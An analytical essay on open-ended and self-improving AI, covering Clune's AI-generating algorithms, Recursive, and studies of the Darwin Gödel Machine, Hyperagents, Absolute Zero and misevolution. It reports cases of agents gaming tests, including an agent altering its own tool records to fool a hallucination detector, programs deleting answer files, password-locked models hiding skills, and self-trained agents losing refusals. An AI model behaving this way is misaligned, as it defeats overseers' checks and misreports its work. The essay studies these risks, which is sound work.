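The third pillar is the training environments, including the reward in each. Clune considered this the hardest and least studied pillar. POET was a first step, but its generator could only vary terrain. Clune and his colleagues then began to use neural networks as generators because these can in principle produce any training data. In one test, a student network learned to recognize handwritten digits four times faster from a generator's images than from real examples, even though no person would recognize those images as digits.

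Clune called the usual approach the *manual path*. Researchers first discover the building blocks of intelligence, such as memory, attention and planning, and then have to combine them. He listed dozens of candidates and expected combining them to be very hard, because a building block that works well with some others may fail with the rest. An AI-generating algorithm also needs building blocks, but he guessed that it needs fewer. He thought such an algorithm was more likely than the manual path to produce general AI first, though he was very uncertain. One reason was that learned features had replaced hand-designed ones in computer vision after 2012. Another was that Darwinian evolution had already produced general intelligence, though with a planet's worth of computation.

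An AI-generating algorithm does not have to be open-ended. It could search for a program that passes the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, and stop when it found one. An open-ended algorithm, in turn, might compose new kinds of music forever and never produce general AI. Clune preferred open-ended algorithms because a distant target gives a search no guidance. For example, selecting bacteria for their IQ test scores would not produce intelligence, because every bacterium scores zero. A target can work when the learner is already close to it, which became important once searches could start from language models.

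### A sudden jump

Clune's greatest worry about the approach is that somebody could start a runaway process without knowing it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI-generating algorithm does little of interest until it has all the key ingredients and enough computation.
2. Nobody knows the complete list of ingredients in advance.
3. Once the last ingredient is in place, the process takes off without further human help.

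A researcher might start an experiment that looked like many failed ones and find the next morning that it had worked. Clune thought this unlikely to happen soon and expected signs of progress first, but he did not rule out a sudden large advance.

How much warning developers get depends largely on whether the ingredients help separately. If each one helps a little, developers will see improvement as they add them. Existing systems are closer to this case. POET and XLand, for example, still worked to some extent when researchers switched off one component, though both were far from general intelligence. Lenski's bacteria are a less reassuring example, because they began to feed on citrate with little outward warning.

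The speed of a takeoff also depends on hardware. If an algorithm needs enormous computation to get from simple agents to clever ones, it will take a long time on ordinary machines, and someone could notice and stop it. An overnight jump is plausible only if the available hardware far exceeds what the process needs. Richard Socher runs Recursive, a company he founded with Clune and others to build self-improving AI. In *Richard Socher’s startup is teaching AI to build itself* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he makes the related objection that self-improvement "is on a spectrum" and still needs computing power. But a company can buy that computing power in advance. In July, Amazon (2026) announced a $410 million agreement to run Recursive's automated research on its cloud service.

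### Values that nobody chose

Clune argues that people have less control over an AI-generating algorithm than over a machine they build piece by piece, so the AI it produces is less likely to share human values. One objection is that building by hand also gives people little control over values. For example, people designed the CoinRun agent's network and learning rule and gave it a correct reward, and it still learned to run past the coin.

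An AI-generating algorithm leaves more decisions to the search, most importantly the choice of reward. In the CoinRun experiments, people could say what the agent was supposed to do. In Clune's third pillar, which generates learning environments, the search also writes the rewards, and people control only the standard by which it judges environments. Clune's most promising candidate for this standard requires that agents from earlier environments master the new one faster than agents starting from scratch, and that they still have something to learn there. Neither requirement concerns what the agents learn, so a series of environments in which agents get steadily better at cheating one another could meet the standard as well as one in which they get better at medicine.

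Socher sees less of a problem. At Recursive, he told Lichtenberg's colleague Jeremy Kahn, "we define the rewards, we define the environments" in which the AI improves itself. If so, humans at Recursive still control part of the third pillar, which should make its system safer but also less of an AI-generating algorithm in Clune's sense. But an AI can still exploit a reward that humans wrote, as Socher's own example shows. An AI told to raise a company's customer-satisfaction score could create a million bots that call the hotline and give top ratings. If told that the ratings must come from real customers, it could offer each caller a $1,000 gift certificate.

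### Competition and cooperation

Clune warns that if researchers drive the search by copying nature's struggle for survival, they may get agents with human vices such as violence, jealousy and deception, because these help an agent survive. The researchers might not notice that their rules encourage such behaviour.

Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will favour selfish AI systems is especially strong for agents trained in simulated survival contests. Natural selection requires variation, inheritance and differences in reproductive success. Hendrycks has to show that competition among AI developers will supply these conditions, which critics can dispute, but the designer of a simulated contest writes all three into the program.

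But selection can also favour cooperation. Suppose that helping another agent uses c units of energy and gives the other agent b units, with b larger than c. If two agents meet only once, each does better by refusing to help. If they instead meet again with probability w after each meeting, and each helps until the other refuses, each gains (b − c)/(1 − w) on average. An agent that refuses from the start receives b once and nothing afterwards, so helping is at least as good when w ≥ c/b. If helping uses 1 unit and gives 3, a one-in-three chance of meeting again is enough. A designer could therefore select for cooperators by changing how often the same agents meet again, without rewarding helping directly.

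A tendency to help relatives can also spread, because relatives are likely to carry the same genes. In *Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting*, Clune, Goldsby and colleagues (2011) set up competition between digital organisms that had different ways of choosing whom to help. Selection favoured those that most accurately identified fellow carriers of the altruist gene.

Cooperation that evolves among agents is only partly reassuring for people, because reciprocity and kin selection favour helping those who can return the help or who share one's genes. The humans outside the simulation do neither. Agents that evolved to be loyal to one another might be indifferent to people, or cooperate against them. Safety therefore depends mainly on whether people's interests affect which agents reproduce, as in the model of human and AI coevolution, and peace within the simulation does not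 ensure that they do.

Clune adds that some people will use vicious competition if they believe it is a faster way to general AI, even if they are wrong. His own review of the evidence gives little reason to believe it. For decades, researchers had let agents compete in worlds that people designed, hoping for an endless arms race, but nothing like the growth of complexity on Earth had resulted. An agent that plays soccer against itself gets better at soccer but never learns to write poetry, because its world contains only soccer. Clune expected more from generating new environments, which can work without direct competition between agents, as in POET, where the walkers never meet.

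### Products that are hard to understand

People who assemble a machine from parts they designed know what each part is for, but a search may produce one very large network that nobody designed. Clune counts this as a further danger, but also gives the main objection, which is that hand-designed networks are already so hard to understand that a little more obscurity may make no difference. He adds that safety depends on how much people understand at about the time AI becomes very powerful, not on what they work out years later.

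The objection is fair for the finished network, but in an ordinary project a reviewer can also study the training data, the reward and the learning rule. An AI-generating algorithm could make all of these obscure as well. For example, a reviewer who looked through the generated digit images would not have known that they taught a network to read digits.

Recent systems are easier to follow in this respect. SPADE writes its environments as ordinary programs. Recursive's *Introducing Flint* describes the Eureka Machine, a system that proposes research ideas, writes the code for them, tests them and decides what to try next. While shrinking a coding model to fit on laptops, it reduced the output layer's weights to 4 bits each, which goes against common practice. An engineer can understand and test that change, but thousands of such changes and their effects on one another are much harder to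 follow, especially if the system makes them faster than people can read them.

### Suffering among simulated agents

Clune's last concern is that an algorithm that copied evolution might make simulated agents suffer, as evolution caused untold suffering in animals on the way to human intelligence. He expected many readers to dismiss this as science fiction. He asks them to imagine a simulation of a human brain and body down to each subatomic particle. He thinks it would probably feel what the original feels, in which case nothing about computers as such rules out feeling. Any method of building AI raises the question of whether the finished system can feel, but the possible suffering of countless earlier agents is particular to this approach.

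Even if the perfect copy of a brain in the thought experiment can feel pain, a small network that steers a two-legged walker may not. A penalty in the reward isn't evidence of pain either. If every attempt lasts T steps, adding a constant k to the reward at each step raises every policy's total by kT and leaves their ranking unchanged. Rewards between −1 and 0 can therefore teach the same behaviour as rewards between 0 and 1, so the minus sign alone can't cause pain. Selection can also work without pain, because a program can delete unsuccessful agents.

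Even a small probability that agents suffer is worth taking seriously when training involves so many of them. In 1,000 training steps, POET tries more than half a million altered copies of a single agent. Clune asks whether society should ban algorithms that cause suffering and concentrate on those that don't. Society would lose little from a ban if a harmless algorithm worked equally well, but nobody has a reliable test for whether an algorithm causes suffering.

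### Whether to publish

Clune felt he should explain why he was encouraging researchers to take a route he considered more dangerous. He believed that technological advances do more good than harm on balance, but conceded that this one could be an exception. That concession greatly weakens his argument, because the average benefit of technologies offers little reassurance about one that may be unusual.

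Clune also thought that society could prepare better if it knew about the approach and its risks. This is a good reason to publish the risks, but a weaker reason to publish a research plan and call for more money to carry it out, as the paper did. He did not have to publish everything, and he left out some ideas for rewarding environment generators because his group was still working on them.

Clune's remaining reason was that he found it hard to imagine nobody would take this path if it is the fastest one to general AI. But publicity can affect how soon someone takes it, even if someone eventually will. Clune wanted substantially more funding, and argued that even a 1–5% chance of the approach coming first would justify a corresponding share of resources, provided the benefits outweigh the risks. If that money speeds up the work, it leaves less time for the safety research he calls essential.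 He acknowledged that very intelligent people disagreed with his decision, and said he had discussed it with them at length.

After co-founding Recursive, Clune defended working on the technology as well as writing about it in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. He expects superintelligence to cure diseases and create abundance. He now says outright that self-improving AI is inevitable, so he argues that it is better if people who care about safety help build it. This makes sense for one careful researcher whose rivals will carry on regardless. But if the rivals all reason the same way, each company's work gives the others more reason to think they cannot stop. The argument also holds only if the careful researcher's contribution to safety outweighs the effect of speeding up the technology, and the essay does not estimate either.

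### Language models came first

Training on text turned out to be the quickest way to broadly capable AI. Language models learned from what people had written, without first having to evolve in simulated worlds. In 2019 Clune had written that no amount of computation spent on training a computer to generate text would suddenly make it sentient, and the success of language models does not settle that question.

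People designed the models' architecture and training rule, but the models learned most of the rest from data. This was not quite the manual path, since nobody had to assemble hundreds of separately designed parts. The models can also learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt while their weights stay fixed, much like the recurrent networks of the second pillar. Clune had allowed for such a mixture. He suggested giving an environment generator access to the internet, and thought the resulting AI might understand people better and be easier for them to understand.

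Current attempts mostly start from language models. The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successor Hyperagents, for example, use them to rewrite an agent's code. Starting from a language model weakens the worry about alien values, because a system that has learned from human writing already has concepts such as harm, fairness and consent, and people can give it instructions in ordinary language. Agents trained to compete for energy in a simulation would have no reason to develop these concepts.

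But a model can know what people value without caring about it. It can also learn to deceive without competing to survive, because human writing is full of the vices that Clune feared competition would produce. Even if a model starts with good values, a long search may change them. Brown and Young's agents kept early preferences after retraining, which suggests that good initial values could last for a while, but those agents went through only two stages of training, and a self-improving system might go through thousands.

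Starting the search from a language model also makes suffering on the way to general AI less of a concern, because the search can skip the long succession of animal-like agents. Language-model agents may themselves be able to suffer, however.

Starting the search from a capable model has a mixed effect on the risk of a sudden jump in capability. The search has less distance to cover, and developers can follow its progress on existing tests. But the model can already write software and run experiments, so it can use these skills to improve itself without the search having to discover them first. The resulting systems also remain hard to understand, since people still cannot read a language model's goals from its weights.

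### Recursive and its rivals

Recursive is the most direct attempt to carry out Clune's programme. The company says on its home page that the fastest path to superintelligence is AI that improves itself through open-ended algorithms, starting with the science of AI and then moving to other sciences. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* names Tim Rocktäschel, who also worked on the prediction-based definition of open-endedness, as another co-founder. Lichtenberg reports that investors valued the company at $4.65 billion.

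Others have similar aims. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* describes a plan in which models power an automated scientist that builds better models. Booth's *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are racing to automate AI research. But automating research is a broader goal than Clune's and need not involve generated worlds or an open-ended search.

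Recursive's early results look more like steady engineering than a sudden jump. *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reports that Recursive's system cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set standard from 79.7 seconds to 77.5. On another benchmark, the system found a way to reach the previous best result 1.3 times as fast. Recursive chose tasks with clear measures of success and tests that it could protect against cheating. Clune had expected fixed targets like these to work when a learner is already close to them. In a larger project, a small team of people and agents built the coding model Flint in under four months, and Recursive says the Eureka Machine helped with nearly every part.

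Recursive says on its home page that it will prioritize safety throughout, and that it must maximize the benefits while reducing the risks. The page gives no tests or limits that would let an outsider judge whether the company is keeping this promise. Clune's essay adds that Recursive will scale up its safety and alignment work "as needed" as the technology becomes more powerful. That is sensible if progress is gradual, as it has been so far. It would fail in the case that worried Clune most in 2019, where researchers recognize the crucial step only after they have taken it.

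Socher also relies on market incentives. He told a *Fortune* conference in December that a company that had spent billions on a badly misaligned AI would turn it off. Lichtenberg remarks that this assumes the AI can be turned off. It also assumes that the company notices the problem and loses money because of it. Socher called it "a major issue" that an AI asked to hack will keep getting better at hacking, but a customer who wants a hacking tool has no reason to complain. He hopes that releasing Flint will calm some fears because people can see it for themselves. However, testing a finished coding model reveals little about how the Eureka Machine would behave with more computing power and less supervision.

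The most specific safety proposal from Recursive's founders is to use open-ended search against the dangers of AI. In *AI that improves itself indefinitely*, a 2026 interview, Socher describes letting one AI attack another from many angles and then training the second to resist. Clune points to methods he and his colleagues developed for finding surprising abilities and failures in existing models. Unlike a fixed set of tests, such a search can keep producing new attacks as the model improves. But it protects the model only against the kinds of failure that the attacker finds and somebody recognizes as failures.

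## Systems that change themselves and game their own tests

A process that keeps whatever passes a test will also keep tricks that pass the test but defeat its purpose. Charles Ofria ran into this with digital organisms, in an anecdote collected by Lehman and colleagues. He wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, without the added effect of faster replication. Whenever a mutation occurred, his program paused, measured how fast the mutant replicated in an isolated test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

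Replication rates stayed constant at first but later began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so the test no longer caught the fast ones. Among fast mutants, only those that happened to halt on those inputs survived, so no organism needed to understand the test.

Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. That helped, but replication rates still rose. Organisms in this world replicate faster if they perform certain tasks, and some now performed them only part of the time, at random. An organism that performs a task half the time has a 50% chance of passing the test, after which it can replicate faster in the main environment. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing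 any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

Repeating the random test would have been less reliable, because an error rate that is acceptable for checking one finished product can be far too high for a search that tests many candidates. An organism that performs the task half the time would pass ten independent tests about once in 1,000 tries. If evolution produced a million such organisms, about 1,000 would pass and then out-replicate the rest.

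Tricks also make up a growing share of the changes that raise the score as real improvements get harder to find. Suppose 1 change in 1,000 raises the score through a trick and 1 in 20 raises it through a real improvement. Tricks then account for about 2% of the changes that raise the score. If real improvements later fall to 1 in 2,000 and tricks stay as common as before, tricks account for about 67%.

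### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, let a coding agent rewrite its own code and tested the results on coding problems. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine uses test scores instead.

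The first agent consists of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights never change, and some Python code around it. The code gives the model two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. Each cycle then has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few working children.
2. A separate language model reads the log of a problem that the parent failed to solve and proposes one general improvement.
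3. The parent carries out the proposal on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 problems. If it can still edit code, it goes on to more, up to 60 or 200 depending on the benchmark and its score.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to the weight w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n), where a is the share of problems it solves and n is the number of working children it has. A childless agent that solves half the problems has a weight of 0.5, about ten times the weight of one that solves a fifth. Once the better agent has nine working children, the two weights are about the same. Weak agents are therefore sometimes chosen as parents, and some of them may lead to better agents.

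Zhang and colleagues ran this for 80 iterations on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python software projects, and on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. They also ran versions with one part removed or simplified.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
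| Always picks the best-scoring parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best SWE-bench agent had ancestors that scored worse than their own parents, which helps explain why the archive mattered so much. Without the archive, a single bad rewrite makes all later ones harder. The comparison is a little uneven, because on SWE-bench the full system cost more than twice as much to run as either the version with no archive or the version in which the starting agent made all the changes.

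The system could also have cheated. The model that proposed improvements could see the hidden tests for the failed problem, so it could have suggested writing the answers into the code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and changes and found no sign of this. Instead, the agents gained finer-grained editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best.

The SWE-bench gains carried over to other settings, which is the best evidence that they were real. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of problems, against 19.0% for the starting agent. It also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used during the search that produced it. By contrast, the agent evolved on Polyglot scored 36.8% there with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, against 35.6% for the starting agent, so much of its gain was probably specific to the model that had run it during testing.

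### A perfect score on a hallucination test

Cheating did appear when Zhang and colleagues used the same system to fix a different fault. In long sessions, the language model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without running the tool. For example, it might write that all the tests had passed when it had not run any. The researchers ran the search for 150 iterations and scored each agent from 0 to 2 on how well it prevented this fault on three coding problems.

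One agent scored 1.67 by partly solving the problem. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage, but had not solved the problem at all. It had changed how it recorded its tool use, against explicit instructions, so the detector no longer flagged anything.

Zhang and colleagues hid the detector's code from the agents during self-modification, and found that the agents cheated more often when they could see it. Hiding the code did not stop the cheating, because the detector relied on records that the agent's own code produced.

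The cheating agent would have ranked first by score alone, and people discovered the cheating only by reading the code change. In a longer search, the trick could spread through an archive to many descendants. The selection rule for coding excludes agents with perfect scores, but an agent that reached 90% by cheating would have about eight times the selection weight of an honest agent at 30%. Their weights would be about level only once the cheating agent had seven working children.

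### An improvement procedure that can change too

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that decides what to improve, and the agents could not change it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed that restriction. A hyperagent is a single program that combines a task agent, which solves problems, with a meta agent, which rewrites agents. The meta agent can edit the whole program, including itself.

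In coding, hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine. They did better in other fields, where people had to adapt the older system by hand. When hyperagents predicted which research papers a conference had accepted, their median score rose from 0 to 71%, although part of the gain came from learning to answer in the required format.

The improvement procedure also worked in a new field. The researchers took meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics, froze them, and had them improve a program for grading mathematics solutions. Within 50 iterations the median score rose from 0 to 63%, while the original meta agent's median was 0. Almost all the benefit came from the meta agent rather than the task agent transferred with it. In the earlier runs, the meta agents had added features such as a memory of past results and a way to track which changes helped.

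This matters for test gaming because a general skill at raising scores could include skill at exploiting weak tests. But the same features can also catch mistakes. In one case, a hyperagent's checks showed that its paper reviewer was accepting 99% of submissions, and after a correction the reviewer's accuracy rose from 49% to 63%.

Hyperagents still cannot edit the tasks or the scoring method. In their safety discussion, Zhang and colleagues treat test gaming as a risk but report no case like the altered tool records. They acknowledge that withholding the final test problems prevents leaks but does not stop agents from gaming the training score. They also acknowledge that such systems might change faster than people can audit them, and that safeguards such as sandboxes may become strained or infeasible as the systems grow more capable. Yet they propose, as future work, letting hyperagents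 modify their own evaluation, which would remove the main barrier that keeps a hyperagent from altering its own score.

### Training on self-made tasks

Other systems change the model's weights instead of the code around it. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on programming puzzles that the models wrote themselves, starting from one trivial program. Each puzzle leaves out a program, its input or its output, and the model has to work out the missing part. Running the code shows whether the answer is right.

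The model receives a reward of 1 for a correct solution. For writing a puzzle, it receives 1 − r, where r is the share of its own attempts that succeed, or 0 if all of them succeed or all fail. This rewards puzzles at the edge of the model's ability. Trained this way, a coding model with 7 billion parameters raised its average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4, without any training problems written by people.

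Checking answers by running code leaves less room for gaming than asking another model to grade them, but the checks have gaps. For example, the method needs programs that always give the same output, but it tests this by running each program only twice. A program that gives a different output once in 100 runs would pass about 98% of the time and enter the collection from which the model draws examples for new puzzles.

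Zhao and colleagues also reported that a model trained from Llama-3.1-8B occasionally produced worrying reasoning, including a stated aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They called this an "uh-oh moment" and concluded that such systems still need human oversight.

This is weak evidence that the model had acquired a dangerous goal. The researchers reported it for only one of the models they trained, gave no rate, and did not say how often the same model wrote such things before training. The model also earned the most reward for puzzles that the solver nearly always failed, so its talk of outsmarting others could have come from trying to write a hard puzzle. But the training rewarded only correct answers, suitable puzzles and the right format, so nothing in it discouraged such reasoning.

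### Four ways to lose caution

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured safety before and after self-improvement more systematically in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, testing changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow. They use *misevolution* to mean self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways.

The study tested changes to the model by comparing four Absolute Zero models with the models they started from. All four gave fewer safe responses on each of three sets of harmful requests. Some of the drops were small. On one set of 400 requests, a general-purpose model's safe responses fell from 64.0% to 59.5%. That drop alone could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why every comparison moved in the same direction. The largest drop was in refusals to write malicious code, where one coding model went from refusing 50 of 160 requests to refusing one.

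This doesn't show a loss of safety training, because the Absolute Zero models began as base models, which normally have had none. SEAgent, which operates a computer and generates its own curriculum, is a clearer case. Before the extra training, it refused a request to add a frightening image to a video to scare viewers, but afterwards it complied. The share of test scenarios in which it completed an unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3%.

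An agent's memory can have a similar effect even if its weights don't change. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent solve software problems for three rounds and store the strategies it learned. With those strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4%. In a simulated customer-service job, another agent behaved safely for over 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began giving refunds too freely.

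In a larger test of memory, the researchers wrote the past experiences themselves. In more than 60% of cases, leading models, including GPT-5, then chose actions that had earned good ratings but harmed someone's interests. Without the memories, none of the models did so. A misleading record can therefore change behaviour, but the test did not measure how often agents would build up such a record on their own.

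In the experiments on tools, agents did tasks in pairs. An agent might first write a tool for unpacking archives, then have a chance to reuse it on an archive designed to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. Across eight models, a language-model judge found unsafe behaviour in 65.5% of the second tasks on average. In another test, agents had to package software projects into which the researchers had inserted malicious code, and even the most cautious model refused only 7.3% of the time. Neither test compares the agents with earlier versions of themselves, so the figures show carelessness rather than a loss of caution. However, any flaw in a saved tool remains when the agent reuses it.

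Finally, Shao and colleagues used an automatic method to improve a coding workflow over 20 iterations. The resulting workflow looked harmless, since it only made three attempts at each problem and chose the best, but refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. If each attempt independently had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals 4.8% of the time (0.363³), close to the measured figure. Attempts at the same request are not independent, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that most of the drop could come from choosing among several attempts, because a refusal rarely looks like the best solution to a coding problem.

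Simple instructions restored some of the lost caution. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories only as references raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Asking agents to check a project's safety before packaging it raised the most cautious model's refusal rate from 7.3% to 69.0%. These agents could evidently recognize many of the dangers but did not check for them unless asked. A short round of safety training after self-training helped less, raising the general-purpose model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%.

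### Weak tests, changed tests and lost caution

These failures have different causes and need different remedies. A weak test rewards the wrong behaviour, so developers need a better test. If an agent changes the test or the evidence the test relies on, developers need to put both out of the agent's reach. Safety can also decline while the score is accurate, because nothing in the process rewards safety, and a better coding test would not fix that.

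Weak tests, and tests that candidate programs tamper with, are also a problem in searches with one fixed goal. GenProg, an older system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, had both problems. When it was repairing a sorting program, the tests checked only whether the output was in order, so GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. In another experiment, a candidate program deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the scoring code then gave perfect marks to every candidate.

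| Case | Cause | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Organisms that halted during testing | Weak test | Test inputs that never varied |
| Sorting program that returned an empty list | Weak test | No check that the numbers were still there |
| Program that deleted the answers | Changed test | Access to the answer files |
| Coding agent that altered its tool records | Changed test | Permission to edit its own record-keeping |
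| Service agent that gave too many refunds | Weak test | Ratings that rewarded pleasing the customer |
| SEAgent after self-training | Lost caution | Training that did not preserve refusals |
| Workflow with three attempts | Lost caution | Selection for coding performance alone |

Ordinary reward hacking explains the cases of weak and changed tests, but altering the tool records also required an agent that could rewrite itself. Freezing the agents would have prevented both the altered records and the OpenClaw agent's additions to its own instructions, while freezing their tasks would have prevented neither.

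Systems can also lose caution without an endless supply of tasks. The workflow improved on a fixed set of coding problems, and the coding agent's memory came from a fixed benchmark. Shao and colleagues note earlier research suggesting that safety training is shallow and easily eroded. They distinguish misevolution from ordinary fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, because in misevolution people do not choose the data, which makes the problem harder to prevent. Their experiments compare each self-trained model with its starting point, not with a copy trained for equally long on tasks that people chose, so they cannot show whether self-made tasks erode caution any faster.

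Open-endedness matters more after a system has found its first way to game a test. In an ordinary project, developers can patch the test and finish before the system finds another way around it. A search with no end point keeps trying new candidates against the patched test, as happened with Ofria's organisms, and an archive can preserve a trick that becomes useful only later. If the system also writes its own tasks, as Absolute Zero does, each new task brings a new test that may have its own weaknesses.

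## Finding capabilities that nobody planned

Even a test that developers have protected from gaming covers only certain skills. Open-ended training may also produce an *unplanned capability*, a skill that no designer, task or reward explicitly specified. Suppose developers train an agent only on generated chase games, where it must escape a pursuer in buildings with doors and loose boxes and is rewarded only for time spent free. If it learns to shut the pursuer out by pushing a box into a doorway, that skill is an unplanned capability. A warehouse robot with the same skill could trap people in a room.

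Several other things can look like an unplanned capability:

- **Unplanned behaviour** is something the agent did, perhaps by accident. A fleeing agent may knock a box into a doorway once without being able to do it again.
- **A planned capability may arrive early.** If the developers expected door-blocking after a month and it appears after a week, they already have a test for it and only need to run it sooner.
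- **A change of score** may involve no new skill, because the agent may simply run faster. Skills can also grow while the score stays flat, if the pursuer trains too and improves just as quickly.

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Blocking a door once therefore doesn't establish that an agent has the skill, and failing to block one doesn't rule it out if the agent wasn't trying.

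They also treat a language model's prompts and surrounding software as conditions of the test, not as parts of the model. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites itself, more than doubled its score on SWE-bench while the weights of its language model stayed the same, so a test of the model alone would have missed the gain.

### Why a failed test proves little

An agent that can block doors may fail a test of door-blocking by chance. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on reasoning in language models, treats capability as a probability of success. If a model fails all 128 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be about 3/128, or 2.3%, because a model with that rate would fail 128 times in a row about 5% of the time. At that rate, it would succeed about 230 times in 10,000 attempts.

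More attempts don't help if the test is unsuitable. Harding and Sharadin imagine using Yuan dynasty vases to test whether someone can tell Ming vases from forgeries. The result is informative only if Yuan and Ming vases are similar enough. Similarly, a test with heavy crates may reveal little about an agent that learned to push light boxes.

The agent may also lack something the skill depends on. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) studies models that handle images as well as text. It compares a model's ordinary performance on a task with its performance when it is given correct results for the earlier steps, and when it is given wrong ones. The developers of the chase agent could similarly put a box beside the door. If the agent then blocks the door, its problem was finding or moving a box.

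A test may also miss a skill because the agent has no reason to use it. If the agent can outrun every pursuer in the test, it gains nothing by blocking doors. Language models can also learn to withhold a skill. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024), models learned to show certain skills only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise, so an ordinary test without the password would have missed skills the models were known to have.

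### Watching the agents

People discovered the best-known unplanned skills in a simulated world by watching the agents play. For *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), OpenAI trained teams of hiders and seekers in a world with movable boxes, ramps and walls. The hiders received 1 point when all of them were out of sight and lost 1 when a seeker saw any of them. The seekers received the opposite, and neither team got a reward for touching objects.

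Six strategies appeared in turn, each pressuring the other team to adapt. The hiders built shelters from boxes, the seekers used ramps to get in, and the hiders learned to keep the ramps away from the seekers. Later, the seekers climbed onto boxes and rode them to the shelters. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *emergent tool use*, the researchers had not known the environment supported some of these strategies.

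The score would have been a poor guide to all this, since one team's gain is the other's loss. Simple statistics have a similar weakness. The total distance that boxes move, for example, can rise whether or not the agents are building anything.

OpenAI also tested the agents more formally, by training them briefly on separate tasks designed to test particular skills. It compared them with agents that started from scratch or had learned by seeking out unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents did better on many of the tasks, but not dramatically better or faster. The researchers had seen the agents place boxes precisely, but the agents could not use this skill elsewhere after a little training. OpenAI suspects that they had learned it in a form entangled with the rest of the game.

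The transfer tests were therefore good evidence that the agents lacked a general building skill, but not that they couldn't build at all. A skill that works only when a seeker is nearby may still be dangerous in that situation.

People can watch only a small sample of a large run, and a small trial run may never produce the skills that appear in the large one. When OpenAI used smaller batches of experience for each update, the agents never learned to defend the ramps in the number of episodes allowed.

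### Hand-written probes

Developers who suspect that an agent has a skill can build a level that calls for it. Stooke and colleagues did this with their XLand agents, using worlds that the training generator could not produce. In one, a purple pyramid stood on an upper floor with no ramp leading to it. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor. It then froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up.

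In another probe, the agent had to put a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one but not near each other. It rearranged them for most of a minute, reached a correct layout, and left them alone. The agent never receives its reward as an input, so it has to recognize success from what it sees.

These episodes are weak evidence of deliberate experimentation, because the researchers picked them as interesting cases. Stooke and colleagues say that throwing objects could be a search for a ramp or just a habit of stirring things up when the agent doesn't know what to do. Success with the cubes is also weak evidence, though the fact that the agent stopped rearranging them is stronger. An agent that kept putting three cubes in a row at random would get the purple one in the middle a third of the time, so it would have an 87% chance of succeeding within five tries.

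The agent also failed when it needed several ramps. In worlds where it had to bridge a chasm, it fell in and got stuck. It is therefore safer to conclude that it could use a ramp it had stumbled on than that it could build ramps.

There is better evidence, from inside the network, that the agent recognises success. Stooke and colleagues recorded the network's internal activity over 30,000 episodes and grouped similar states. They then labelled each group by whether the agent was usually earning reward in those states. The labels distinguished rewarding from unrewarding states with a balanced accuracy of at least 80%, where guessing would give 50%. The network's activity therefore contained information about success across many episodes, not only a few chosen ones. This doesn't prove that the agent used the information to decide when to stop. To test that, researchers would have to alter the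 relevant activity and see whether the agent stopped too early or carried on.

Probes provide much stronger evidence when researchers repeat them and count the results. Stooke and colleagues took 13 checkpoints from the last generation of agents and played every pairing in 1,000 worlds. In one game, each agent could use either of two spheres, and choosing the right one avoided a conflict with the other player. Later checkpoints avoided conflict more often when they played copies of themselves, but their average return did not necessarily rise, so researchers tracking only the score could have missed the change.

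### Brief further training

When an agent fails a probe, developers can train it briefly on that task to find out whether it can learn the skill quickly. Stooke and colleagues trained their agent for another 100 million steps, or about 30 minutes, on each of several hand-written tasks. Its reward rose by 340% on average. In most of the tasks, an agent trained from scratch for the same time earned no reward.

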